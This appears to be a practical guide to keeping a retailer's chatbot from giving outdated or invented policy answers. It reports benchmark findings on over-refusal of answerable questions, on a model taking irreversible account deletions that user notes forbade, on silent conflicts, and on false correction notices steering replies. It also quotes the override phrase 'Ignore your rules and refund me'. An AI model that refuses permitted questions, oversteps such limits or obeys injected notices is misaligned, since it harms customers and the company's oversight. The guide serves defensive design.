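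The researchers then gave one valid answer three supporting documents and another only one. The model was more likely to leave out the answer with less support, and accuracy fell by up to 8%. Including up to three documents that promoted a false answer cut accuracy by 46%. Giving each document to a separate copy of the model and letting the copies debate for up to three rounds raised RAMDocs scores by only 2 to 6 percentage points. With five passages, three rounds take 15 calls to the model, not counting the step that combines the answers after each round. The percentages don't carry over to a shop, because the models are from 2024 and the questions concerned different people or things with the same name. Still, the retailer can't assume that the chatbot will follow one updated page over three outdated ones.

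It's better to find the gift guide before a customer does. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that searches a police department's policy library for conflicting provisions. It found 16 of the 26 known conflicts in its test (61.5%). That sample is very small, but it suggests that automated checks will miss some conflicts. With 60 documents, an employee can search for every "30 days" and "$4.90", then look through the likely pages for wordings such as "a month".

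### The system prompt against a document

Developers train many models to rank instructions by where they come from. In this **instruction hierarchy**, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by a tool, such as a search result. The ranking is mainly for security. It should keep the bot from obeying a customer who writes "Ignore your rules and refund me", or from following instructions in a web page.

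The hierarchy can lead the bot to give outdated information. Suppose the retailer changes the delivery fee on its website to $5.90 but forgets to update the system prompt, which still lists $4.90. The new fee reaches the model as a search result, which ranks at the bottom of the hierarchy, while the system prompt ranks at the top. A model that applies the ranking strictly would quote the old fee. It might instead treat both fees as facts rather than instructions, in which case the hierarchy doesn't determine which one it quotes.

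Models don't consistently follow the ranking that puts the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. In *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley and Kan, 2026), they followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of conflicts on average, and the user over a tool's output in 69.6%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format, wording and style. Some favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and others favored neither. Neither test covered conflicts between a system prompt and a company's own document, so they show only that rank is an unreliable way to settle such a conflict.

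Adding more ranks doesn't seem to help. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) describes ManyIH-Bench, a test with up to 12 ranks of instruction. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5% on it, despite scoring above 99% on tests with two ranks. The retailer can avoid the problem by keeping the fee only in the database and using the system prompt to instruct the bot to look it up.

### A correction beside the old text

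An employee who adds an "UPDATE" line to the prompt is relying on the model to prefer the newer text. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether models do this. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced any older ones they conflicted with. At first, one statement gave the current answer and the other three were unrelated. They then replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated answer.

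Both models had answered all 74 questions correctly before the swap. Afterward, Qwen2.5 7B got 44.6% right and Qwen3 14B got 87.8%, and every new mistake was the outdated answer. The test was harsh in that its "current" facts were often false in the real world, such as a new author for *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the outdated statement often matched what the models had learned in training. A 30-day return window might have a little of the same advantage because it is so common.

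*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on systems that save a model's processing of a text and reuse it for later questions, as a provider's cache does. When the text goes out of date, a company can either process a corrected version or keep the saved one and supply corrections beside it. Shepard tested how much those corrections could fix.

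Each test gave the model, Llama 3.1 8B, a 6,000-token text about invented people, projects and places, in which one fact was out of date. It also gave the model between 1 and 512 one-sentence updates, only one of which corrected that fact. The model had to combine two facts to answer. A comparable question for the retailer would be about returning boots, when one page classes boots as footwear and the correction changes the return window for footwear. Shepard kept only the 228 questions that the model got right from a corrected text and wrong from the outdated one, so the scores measure how many answers a correction fixed that would otherwise have been wrong.

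A single correction repaired about a third of them. The result was almost the same whether the model reread the old text with the correction or used its saved processing, as long as the system had processed the correction with the old text in view. With 512 updates pasted in together, the share repaired fell to 9%. The number of competing revisions caused most of the drop, since the same amount of text that revised nothing lowered the share much less. Searching the updates and supplying only the most relevant ones kept the share at 23.5%.

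The model did better on questions that needed only one fact. It used the correction about 63% of the time with one update and about 80% with 32. Updates beyond that made no measurable difference. Most questions about a delivery fee need only one fact.

The wording of the correction had a far larger effect. Shepard wrote the same correction in five forms and tested each one separately alongside the old text, using the two-fact questions.

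| Form of the correction | How it might read for the retailer | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Prose that names the question | "On how long customers have to return an order, the answer is now 21 days." | 93% |
| Question with a labeled answer | "Question: How long do customers have to return an order? Current answer: 21 days." | 92% |
| Bare fact | "The return window is 21 days." | 44% |
| Fact inside ordinary prose | "After its spring review, the policy team set the return window at 21 days." | About 34% |
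| Label that names nothing | "Current value: 21 days." | 11% |

*Shares from Shepard; the example wordings are adapted to the retailer.*

When Shepard used the question-and-answer form with a false value, the model gave that value 87.7% of the time, against 0.9% when there was no update, and never gave the true answer. Its use of the correction therefore didn't depend on whether the correction was relevant and true. Apparently, any text that states the customer's question and offers an answer can determine the reply.

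These results come mainly from one small model released in 2024 and from synthetic texts. *How Language Models Choose Sides* found that the same model usually obeys the user over the system prompt, so it may be unusually poor at settling conflicts. In a brief check, Qwen3 8B used the ordinary prose correction 58% of the time and the question-and-answer form 94% of the time, a smaller gap in the same direction. A separate test on long clinical texts also supports the finding, with question-and-answer corrections raising accuracy on outdated facts from 10.5% to 65.5%. But Shepard tested the five wordings only with a single correction, so a well-worded one may not still work among hundreds.

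Shepard's main advice is to rebuild the saved material when facts change and use corrections only until then. The paper also tested ways to reduce the computing needed to rebuild memories that are trained and compressed. Joining eight separately trained memories lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, but about half of that loss came from duplicated start markers and was easy to recover. Over 13 updates, training a memory on new material alone took about one-fifteenth of the computing needed to start again, but left it no better than a memory that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the earlier training data kept the quality and took about half the computing of a fresh start. Rebuilding is much easier for a retailer with an ordinary system prompt, who only has to rewrite two lines and let the provider process the new text.

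### Writing a correction notice

Sometimes a retailer can't replace the old text at once. The returns page may need approval from a lawyer, for example, or a vendor may control the document. A temporary notice can then go into the context beside the old text, and Shepard's results suggest phrasing it as the questions customers ask:

> Customers have 21 days from delivery to return orders placed on or after 1 March, and 30 days from delivery to return orders placed before 1 March. Delivery costs $5.90 for orders placed on or after 1 March, and $4.90 for orders placed before 1 March.

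Each fact should have only one notice. If the fee rises again to $6.40 in May, the employee should edit the existing notice rather than add another. The software should supply only the notices relevant to the customer's question, and the employee should delete each notice once the page itself is correct.

The business should also control who can write notices, because a false one could work almost as well as a true one. Text from customers, product reviews or outside websites should never enter the same store as notices. Shepard's experiment doesn't show that a current model would be as easily misled, but requiring an employee's approval takes very little effort.

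### A new rule against an earlier reply

At 23:50 on 28 February, the bot tells a customer that delivery costs $4.90. She places her order at 00:10 and asks the bot to confirm the fee. The database now lists a different fee, but the conversation still contains the old one.

A benchmark by Pandey tests a similar conflict, between a system's stored notes about a user and the company's written procedures. In one of its 52 scenarios, the notes record that the user has always deployed software to one server address, while the procedure requires a new one. The model receives both texts with a neutral request and acts, and a program checks which text it followed. Three models went through every scenario in three setups: notes last, procedure last, and notes last with an explicit instruction that the procedure takes absolute precedence.

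| Model | Notes last | Procedure last | Notes last, with precedence instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 69% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% | 97% | 100% |

*Share of decided runs that followed the procedure in conflicts over facts, from Pandey.*

All three models followed the procedure more often when it came last, just before the request. The same was true in conflicts over which steps to follow, but not in conflicts over format. This could be a problem for a bot that keeps its policy in the system prompt, because its earlier replies are closer to the customer's latest question than the prompt is. Looking up the policy again puts the new text near the end, so the retailer's software should make the bot repeat its lookups after a policy changes, even if the answer is already in the conversation.

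The precedence instruction helped the two stronger models, but they still went against it in up to 17% of decided runs across the four types of conflict. Worryingly, when the procedure required an irreversible action that the notes forbade, such as deleting accounts, GPT-OSS-20B took the action in 28% of runs without the general instruction and 90% with it. If a retailer writes "the newest policy always wins" to settle which delivery fee applies, the line may also override a customer's request never to cancel an order without asking her.

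In 89% of all runs, the model also didn't mention the disagreement. When it acted through a tool, 98.8% of runs contained no text for the user. Many support bots write a reply after using a tool, so the 98.8% figure may overstate the problem for them. But the customer at 00:10 needs to be told that the fee changed at midnight and that the earlier figure no longer applies to new orders. A reply of just "$5.90" would give her the right fee without explaining the earlier one. The retailer can have its software add a reminder to conversations that were open during the change.

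### A precedence rule

The retailer can decide in advance which text should win. A workable rule has four steps:

1. Find the date on which the answer depends, usually the order date, and discard every statement that doesn't cover it. Keep undated statements for the next step.
2. Of the statements left, keep those from the source with the most authority.
3. If these still disagree, keep the one written for the narrower case.
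4. If they still disagree, or if nothing is left, pass the customer to a person and report the problem to whoever owns the policy.

For the second step, the retailer needs to rank its sources. It might put the checkout database and its formal policies first, then help pages and the system prompt, then marketing texts such as the gift guide, and finally staff chat messages and the bot's own earlier replies.

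Suppose its returns policy also allows 60 days for faulty goods, 14 days for sale items and 45 days for gifts. The rule then works as follows.

| Question | Date | Authority | Narrower case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return boots ordered 27 February | Removes the 21-day rule | Policy outranks the gift guide | Not needed | 30 days |
| Return boots ordered 1 March | Removes the dated 30-day rule | Policy outranks the gift guide's undated 30 days | Not needed | 21 days |
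| Delivery fee for an order placed at 00:10 on 1 March | Removes the fee for earlier orders | Database outranks the old prompt line and the earlier reply | Not needed | $5.90 |
| Return faulty boots ordered 1 March | Both rules apply | Both are in the policy | The rule on faulty goods is narrower | 60 days |
| Return a sale item bought as a gift on 1 March | Both rules apply | Both are in the policy | Neither is narrower | A person decides |

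A simpler rule of always using the newest text would fail whenever someone added an unreliable one. For example, the bot would use a colleague's guess from yesterday over a policy approved last month. The test set in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* deliberately includes such cases. About a third of its policy topics also have a recent staff chat message that states a wrong value.

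Because the four steps put authority before specificity, a general rule in a formal policy can override a legitimate exception on a help page. If the 60 days for faulty goods appeared only on the help page, the second step would discard it and the bot would answer "21 days". The retailer can avoid this by putting exceptions in the same document as the rule, or by comparing authority only between statements about the same case. Putting specificity first would be riskier, since a very specific chat message could then override the policy.

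The date may also be unclear. If a customer orders on 28 February and adds a second pair of boots on 2 March, the retailer has to decide whether that counts as one order or two. And if someone types "12 days" into the formal policy by mistake, a bot following the rule will use the wrong figure, because the formal policy has the highest authority.

The rule also doesn't settle what the company owes a customer who relied on a wrong answer. In the midnight example, it correctly gives $5.90 as the current fee, but the bot had promised $4.90 twenty minutes earlier. The retailer may decide to honor the lower fee, and the Air Canada case, in which the chatbot contradicted another page of the airline's website, gives it good reason to. It could instruct the bot to transfer every customer who quotes an earlier promise to a human agent, or let the bot honor the promise automatically when the difference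 is small.

### Settling the conflict before the model reads it

The retailer can write the four steps into the system prompt for the model to apply, or have its software apply them first and put only the text they select in the context. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) provides the best evidence for the second approach, using 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for.

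Ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. Reordering the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the top five results still contained both versions for 97% of questions, and one of the two models that read them gave worse answers than it had without the reordering. When the system replaced each old fact as the new one arrived, the current version came first for 97% of questions and no outdated version appeared with it.

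Murshed then compared two systems that returned the same top result for all 468 test questions. One had removed the outdated versions and the other had kept them. Answers based on the second system's results were less accurate, by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 points with the other. The models were given no dates in this comparison, so the difference should be smaller for a retailer that provides them. However, Poikarayil and colleagues' models still made mistakes when they had information about which statement was newer.

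To remove an old version, the software has to detect that two texts concern the same fact. When later statements shortened a name, a system that relied on exact names fell from 97% to 17%. Approximate matching brought it back to 71%, and also applying that matching to the question raised it to 83%. The same problem arises if the gift guide uses the phrase "swap it within 30 days" and never mentions returns. With 60 documents, an employee can tag every passage about the return window with the same label, its source and the order dates it covers, instead of relying on software to match them.

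Software can then apply the first two steps of the rule exactly, filtering by order date and then by source. The third step is harder to automate because it requires recognizing that "faulty boots" is a narrower case than "boots". A current model can probably do that well if it receives only the two rules that apply, or an employee can mark the exceptions in advance. If two different figures still remain, the software can force a handover, which is safer than relying on the model to mention the disagreement.

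Letting the model resolve conflicts takes less preparation and handles untagged texts better, but it produces scattered errors that are hard to spot. If 1,000 customers a day asked questions on which the sources disagreed, and the bot ignored the precedence rule 13% of the time, as Llama 3.3 70B did in conflicts over facts, 130 of them would get the wrong answer. Resolving conflicts in software removes most of that variation, but one wrong tag would give every affected customer the same wrong answer, so an employee should check the tags whenever a policy changes.

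## Policies the bot invents

A precedence rule lets the bot choose between two company statements, but it doesn't help when the company has made no statement. Suppose a customer writes, "My boots arrive while I'm abroad. Can you pause the 21 days until I'm back?" None of the retailer's 60 documents covers this. The bot should tell her that it has no information on pausing and pass her to a person. It might instead invent a policy and reply that the retailer adds 14 days for customers who give notice before delivery. Some shops might well offer that, and the customer can't tell that this retailer doesn't.

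### How a gap becomes a rule

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens whether or not the context contains the relevant rule. After "Yes, we can extend your return window by", a number of days has to follow, and training on thousands of other shops' terms makes "14" or "30" likely. The model could have begun with "I don't have that information", but once a reply starts with "Yes", the most natural continuation is a rule that supports it, worded just like a real one.

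An invented rule differs from an outdated or misapplied one in what the company's sources contain, so the retailer needs a different fix. The customer in this table ordered on 1 March and received her parcel on 3 March.

| Error | Reply | What the sources contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | "You have 30 days." | 30 days, for earlier orders only | Remove or date the old text |
| Misapplied rule | "Your 21 days end on 22 March." | 21 days from delivery, so 24 March | Calculate the deadline in code |
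| Invented rule | "We'll pause the 21 days while you're away." | Nothing about pauses | Write a rule, or have the bot decline |

Refreshing the index fixes the first error but not the third. A bot that faithfully follows a badly drafted rule isn't inventing anything either.

Updates also create new gaps in the bot's information. After 1 March, customers will ask why delivery costs more, whether the extra dollar buys faster shipping and whether loyal customers still pay $4.90. If the new delivery page contains only the price, the bot has no source for the answers. The employee who changes the fee should also list the questions the change will raise and write answers to them.

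### Air Canada, Cursor and Woolworths

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The bot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to an Air Canada page whose rule excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

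In February 2023, an airline employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. A year later, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

The tribunal never established why Air Canada's bot gave the wrong answer, and it noted that the company had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The press often calls the error a hallucination. For example, Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, cites an executive who counts it among the errors of "hallucinating" chatbots. But the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may well have used prewritten replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. The case shows that a company may have to pay when its bot contradicts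 its website, but not whether a different way of updating the bot would have prevented the error.

Cursor, a programming tool, is a much clearer case of invention. In April 2025, its users found that switching devices logged them out. They emailed support, and an AI bot called "Sam" told them the logouts were expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. According to eWeek, the bot described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. Customers canceled their subscriptions, and cofounder Michael Truell apologized for the bot's incorrect response.

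Cursor had changed how it secured login sessions. According to an account in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the logouts apparently came from a timing bug on slow connections. The company fixed the bug, refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labeling AI replies to support emails.

The bot's explanation was plausible because some software companies do limit the number of devices. The company was still investigating, so nobody could have given the bot the right explanation yet. But a short notice that some users were being logged out and that engineers were looking into it would have given the bot something true to tell them. The retailer needs similar notices when a change goes wrong, for example if a new checkout charges some customers twice. The published accounts don't describe the documents or instructions Sam had, so outsiders can't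 tell whether better retrieval or a stricter prompt would have prevented the answer.

Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, drew attention in early 2026 for talking about its "mother", but a language model didn't invent those remarks. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* quotes the company as saying that Olive dates from 2018 and that people had written a number of its responses about birthdays. Uri Gal, a business professor, explains in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered an old scripted reply. Woolworths has since removed the lines.

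Olive's prices for some canned tomatoes also differed from those on the website, according to a test by the newspaper The Age that Particle.news describes in *Woolworths Reins In 'Olive' After Odd Banter and Pricing Errors*. Gal suggests that Olive had a weak connection to live price data. That is a reasonable guess, but the quoted prices could also have come from another store or from the model itself. The birthday lines support a firmer conclusion, that old scripts can stay in use for years. When the retailer raises its delivery fee, someone should also search the bot's prewritten replies for "$4.90".

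### When the company has to pay

Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

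Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. So a correct returns page might not protect the retailer if its bot promised a pause that didn't exist.

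Under the same reasoning, the customer going abroad would have to show that she relied on the promise and lost money as a result. If she would otherwise have had a friend return the boots in time, her loss is roughly what she paid for the boots minus what they are worth to her now. If she would have missed the deadline anyway, the false promise caused her no loss.

The decision left open whether a warning or contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to its terms but didn't provide the relevant text, so the tribunal couldn't assess them. Woolworths warns customers that Olive may make mistakes, which Gal finds hard to reconcile with promoting it as a trusted source. A small-claims decision in one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, so a retailer needs advice on its own country's law. Still, the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot works, so it would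 apply equally to outdated and invented answers.

### Answering from text that lacks the answer

A chatbot that uses retrieval can still invent policies, because a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. For example, a question about pausing the return window will bring up the returns page, which covers deadlines at length but doesn't mention pauses.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, examined this situation. It calls a context sufficient for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in it. The definition depends only on the question and the text, so software can apply it without knowing the correct answer. A context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so an outdated returns page can qualify.

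They labeled 115 difficult questions by hand and compared how models answered with and without sufficient text.

| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient text | Wrong answers, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% |

*From Joren and colleagues. The remaining answers were correct.*

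On another set of questions, adding retrieved text made the models decline less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval but only 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of that drop is an improvement, since the text often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of related text also makes a model more confident.

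These models are from 2024, but Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found the same tendency in Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were about immigration, studying abroad and software, and each had three parts. In one question, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material might cover only the first two parts. Some of the material also invited a conclusion about the missing part.

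When the prompt only supplied the material, Haiku made an unsupported claim for 71% of the question parts that the material did not cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Both also added something unsupported to about a quarter of the parts that it did cover. The study is a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, so the exact rates matter less than how readily both models filled the gaps. Customers tend to ask several things at once, and two correct answers in a reply make an invented third more believable.

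### The three methods compared

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They built a bot for a company's referral program, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The rules fill 12 files totaling 47,000 tokens, a little less than the retailer's library. The bot searches these files and looks up customer records before it replies.

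The test used 500 real conversations that an older bot had failed to handle, so they were harder than average. A language model flagged every answer that contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule about what the bot may disclose. The test also measured how often the bot addressed what the customer needed, by answering, asking a question or handing over.

| System | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed |
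|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with a prompt improved by software | 59% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's conversations | 14% | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained by reinforcement learning | 9% | 72% |

*From Stoianov and colleagues. Every system could search the documents.*

GPT-5.5's flagged share barely changed, from 17.5% to 17.1%, when it received the entire set of documents instead of having to search. The best trained model's rate went from 8.3% to 8.2% when it received exactly the right passages in place of its search results. So in this test, missing documents caused few of the errors, and most came from how the models used the text they had. If a retailer moves its library from an index into the prompt, or the other way round, its bot probably won't invent much less.

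Training and the choice of model both mattered far more. But this training taught the model to stick to the text it had retrieved, and didn't store the company's policies in its weights.

The reinforcement learning scored each practice answer with a formula whose core is

*R* = *p* × (0.3 + 0.7*c*)

*p* is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and *c* measures how much of a human agent's verified information the answer includes. Suppose the evidence supports three of the bot's four claims, and the answer includes half of the agent's verified information. Its score is 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. If the bot drops the unsupported claim, *p* rises to 1 and the score to 0.65. Both parts are necessary. When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, 77% of answers contained flagged errors, and when they rewarded only supported claims, the model addressed fewer customers'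 needs.

The results in live use were much better than on the hard test set. Human reviewers found unsupported facts in 5.0% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 0.6% of the final model's. In a separate live trial, the new bot closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the older bot, which followed fixed procedures. Reviewers found at least one error of any kind in 9.3% of the new bot's conversations and 25.9% of the old one's. A retailer that avoids language models for fear that they will invent facts may end up with more errors of other kinds. These are the company's own figures from one program in one language, and the trial lasted eight days.

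LinkedIn reports an even larger improvement without describing any new training. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), ordinary retrieval systems made unsupported claims in 4.8% to 6.2% of simulated replies. The full system, which has explicit rules to prefer retrieved articles over the model's own knowledge, made them in less than 0.1%. But a language model judged the replies in the company's own simulation, and even a few mistakes by the judge could substantially change a rate that low.

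### Training on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning that stores new facts in a model's weights can make the model less accurate about other facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than ones that match what they already know, and that their tendency to hallucinate rises in proportion to how many of the unfamiliar facts they learn.

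Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the effect using invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a small model about some of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions. In some versions, all the questions on one subject, such as majors, were about people the model had never seen. These versions lost more than half their accuracy on the majors of people they had already learned about, and also did worse on real-world questions.

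The researchers traced this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its input. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding wording. A retailer's bot with the same problem might answer every "What does delivery to … cost?" with the usual fee, whatever country the customer names.

The damage grew with the share of unfamiliar facts, and it was worse when a subject contained no familiar facts, even if there was little new material. This is worrying for a retailer, because almost all of its policies are unfamiliar to a general-purpose model. Adding a few familiar facts late in training undid much of the damage, so the retailer could end each round of training with policies that the model already reproduces correctly. Most of the experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights, but Dang and colleagues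 also ran key tests on models of up to 32 billion.

Training a bot on past conversations with human agents poses a subtler problem. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from human agents' replies and could fully verify only 74.8% from the sources their bot could access. The rest may still have been true, since the agents could see customer records that the bot couldn't, and some rules didn't appear in any document. If an employee checks the payment system and writes "Your refund went out yesterday", a model trained on that reply learns to make such statements without checking.

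The company used the unverified claims to find gaps in its documents and tools. The retailer could do the same even if it never trains a model. For example, if an agent keeps telling customers that the warehouse accepts returns a day late, the retailer should either write that policy down or end the practice.

### Telling the bot to decline

The cheapest remedy is a line in the system prompt, such as this one:

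> Use only the policy text and order data supplied here. If they don't cover part of a question, tell the customer which part and offer to connect her with a person.

When Mohammadi added one sentence of this kind, Haiku's rate of unsupported claims about missing parts dropped from 71% to 0%, and Llama's from 90% to 6%. No other remedy helps as much for so little work, so every business chatbot should have such a sentence.

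The bot can still overstate what the text covers. In Mohammadi's test, the source material stated that "many" job sites prohibit bots, but the answer was a flat "no". A score that most programs require was given as the score needed. If the retailer's page promises refunds "usually within five working days", the bot may promise the money by Friday, which a customer would take as a firm commitment even though the company never made one.

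According to Mohammadi, Setiawan (2026) found in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* that telling small models to decline worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. So the instruction won't make the bot decline when an outdated passage in the index seems to answer the question.

Training a model on examples of declining is less reliable. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 questions, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On one test, the model then declined at most about 2% of questions, compared with 12% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. The reinforcement learning by Stoianov and colleagues probably did better because it penalized each unsupported claim, whereas the Mistral model only imitated sample answers.

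### Checking claims before the customer sees them

Software can check whether the text is sufficient before the bot answers. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this check, and it agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. They advise against always declining when the text is insufficient, because models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, often from general knowledge. That advice suits trivia better than a shop's terms, where declining does little harm if the check also covers order data and tool results.

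A second check can run after the bot drafts its answer. Software splits the draft into claims and compares each with the retrieved text. "You have 21 days, and we'll pause them while you're away" contains two claims, and only the first has a source. The bot then removes the second claim or hands the conversation to a person. The check takes at least one more call to a model and delays the reply.

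Having a model check its own drafts can bring only modest gains. When Stoianov and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the share that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%. A model that generates a plausible but invented policy may also fail to catch it on review, so a separate checker with access to the sources is a better choice.

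Checkers make mistakes too. Mohammadi had two models judge the same replies, which Haiku had written under the stricter instruction. One found unsupported additions in 2% of the parts that the material covered, and the other in 17%. RAGAS, a standard automated measure, counted the statement "I don't have that information" as unsupported, so a checker based on it could block the reply that the retailer wants.

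A checker can raise many false alarms. Suppose 1% of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations contain an invented policy, and a checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It stops 80 conversations with invented policies, misses 20 and flags 297 good ones, so almost four in five of its alarms are false. The retailer can reduce false alarms by checking only replies that contain an amount, a deadline or a promise.

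### Quoting the policy or handing over

For terms where every word matters, the model can choose a passage and the software can insert it unchanged. This prevents the bot from turning "usually" into "always" or adding a pause to the return window. But a customer who asks about her boots gets a paragraph of policy and has to apply it herself. The model can also choose the wrong passage, or choose the right one and add an invented promise. For the return window, the retailer could combine the quoted text with a deadline calculated in code. The quoted text should come from the current document, because a separate copy in the bot's scripts could go out of date, as Olive's lines did.

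The bot should hand over to a person when the company has no policy or the request needs someone's judgment, but doing so too often is expensive. If 5% of the retailer's conversations go to a person and each takes six minutes, that's 500 conversations and 50 hours of work a day. The cost should fall if employees record why the bot handed over. After 20 customers ask about pausing the return window, for example, someone can write a rule that lets the bot answer the next customer who asks.

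### Refusing questions the policy answers

As with stale answers, a low rate of invented policies means little unless the retailer also counts needless refusals. If the returns page gives a 21-day window but the bot tells a customer it has no information, she may keep boots she could have returned.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in more than 30 models. They took questions that models could answer from the text and introduced faults, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false assumption. Some faults were minor enough that the model should still answer. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

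When given several documents, the best model refused for the right reason only 47.4% of the time. That score also counts a refusal as wrong if the model misidentifies the fault, so the model didn't necessarily invent an answer in the other cases. The reason still matters to a customer. If the bot can't find her order, she can give it the order number, but if the retailer has no policy on pauses, she needs to talk to a person.

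Newer models also decline too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a large Qwen3 model wrongly declined at a rate of 12%, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to do so more. With Mohammadi's added sentence, that Llama model began to withhold 7% of the answers that the material contained, while Haiku withheld none. At 7%, a bot that receives 1,000 answerable questions a day about returns would fail to answer 70 of them.

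A policy's wording can make these refusals more or less likely. A cautious bot may decline to tell a customer whether sandals have the same 21-day window as boots if the page mentions only "footwear purchased online". If the page reads "all items, including shoes and sale items", the bot has a direct answer and less reason to decline or guess.

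## Testing a change and tracing an answer afterwards

The retailer needs a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, and it should run them before any change goes live. If an employee changes the return window and asks the bot one question about it, a correct reply is little evidence that the bot will handle late parcels, February orders or faulty boots correctly. Some wrong answers will still get through, so the retailer also needs records detailed enough for staff to explain them.

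### Writing the test questions

The questions should cover the new rule, its exceptions, orders on both sides of the effective date, and rules that the change shouldn't have affected. In this sample, the March customer ordered on 1 March and received her boots on 3 March.

| What it tests | Situation or question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New rule, last day | The March customer asks on 24 March whether she can return her boots | Yes, but today is the last day |
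| New rule, one day later | She asks on 25 March | No, her time ran out on 24 March |
| Old rule, last minute | Ordered 28 February at 23:55, delivered 10 March, asks on 5 April | Yes, until 9 April |
| Exception | A sole has come off the March customer's boots, and she asks on 20 April | Yes, until 2 May, under the 60 days for faulty goods |
| False assumption | "I have 30 days, don't I?" (the March customer) | No, 21 days |
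| Rule that hasn't changed | "How long does a refund take?" | Usually within five working days |
| Gap in the policy | "Can you pause the 21 days while I'm abroad?" | The bot has no information on this and offers a person |

Someone who knows the policy should write the correct answers to the test questions before seeing the bot's replies, since a fluent wrong answer is easy to accept. Thirty cases, each worded ten ways, make 300 questions. Past conversations are the best source of wordings, and every mistake that turns up later should become a new question.

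Most of these questions concern dates that are still in the future when the retailer runs the test, so the retailer needs a test copy of the bot with invented orders and a date the tester can set.

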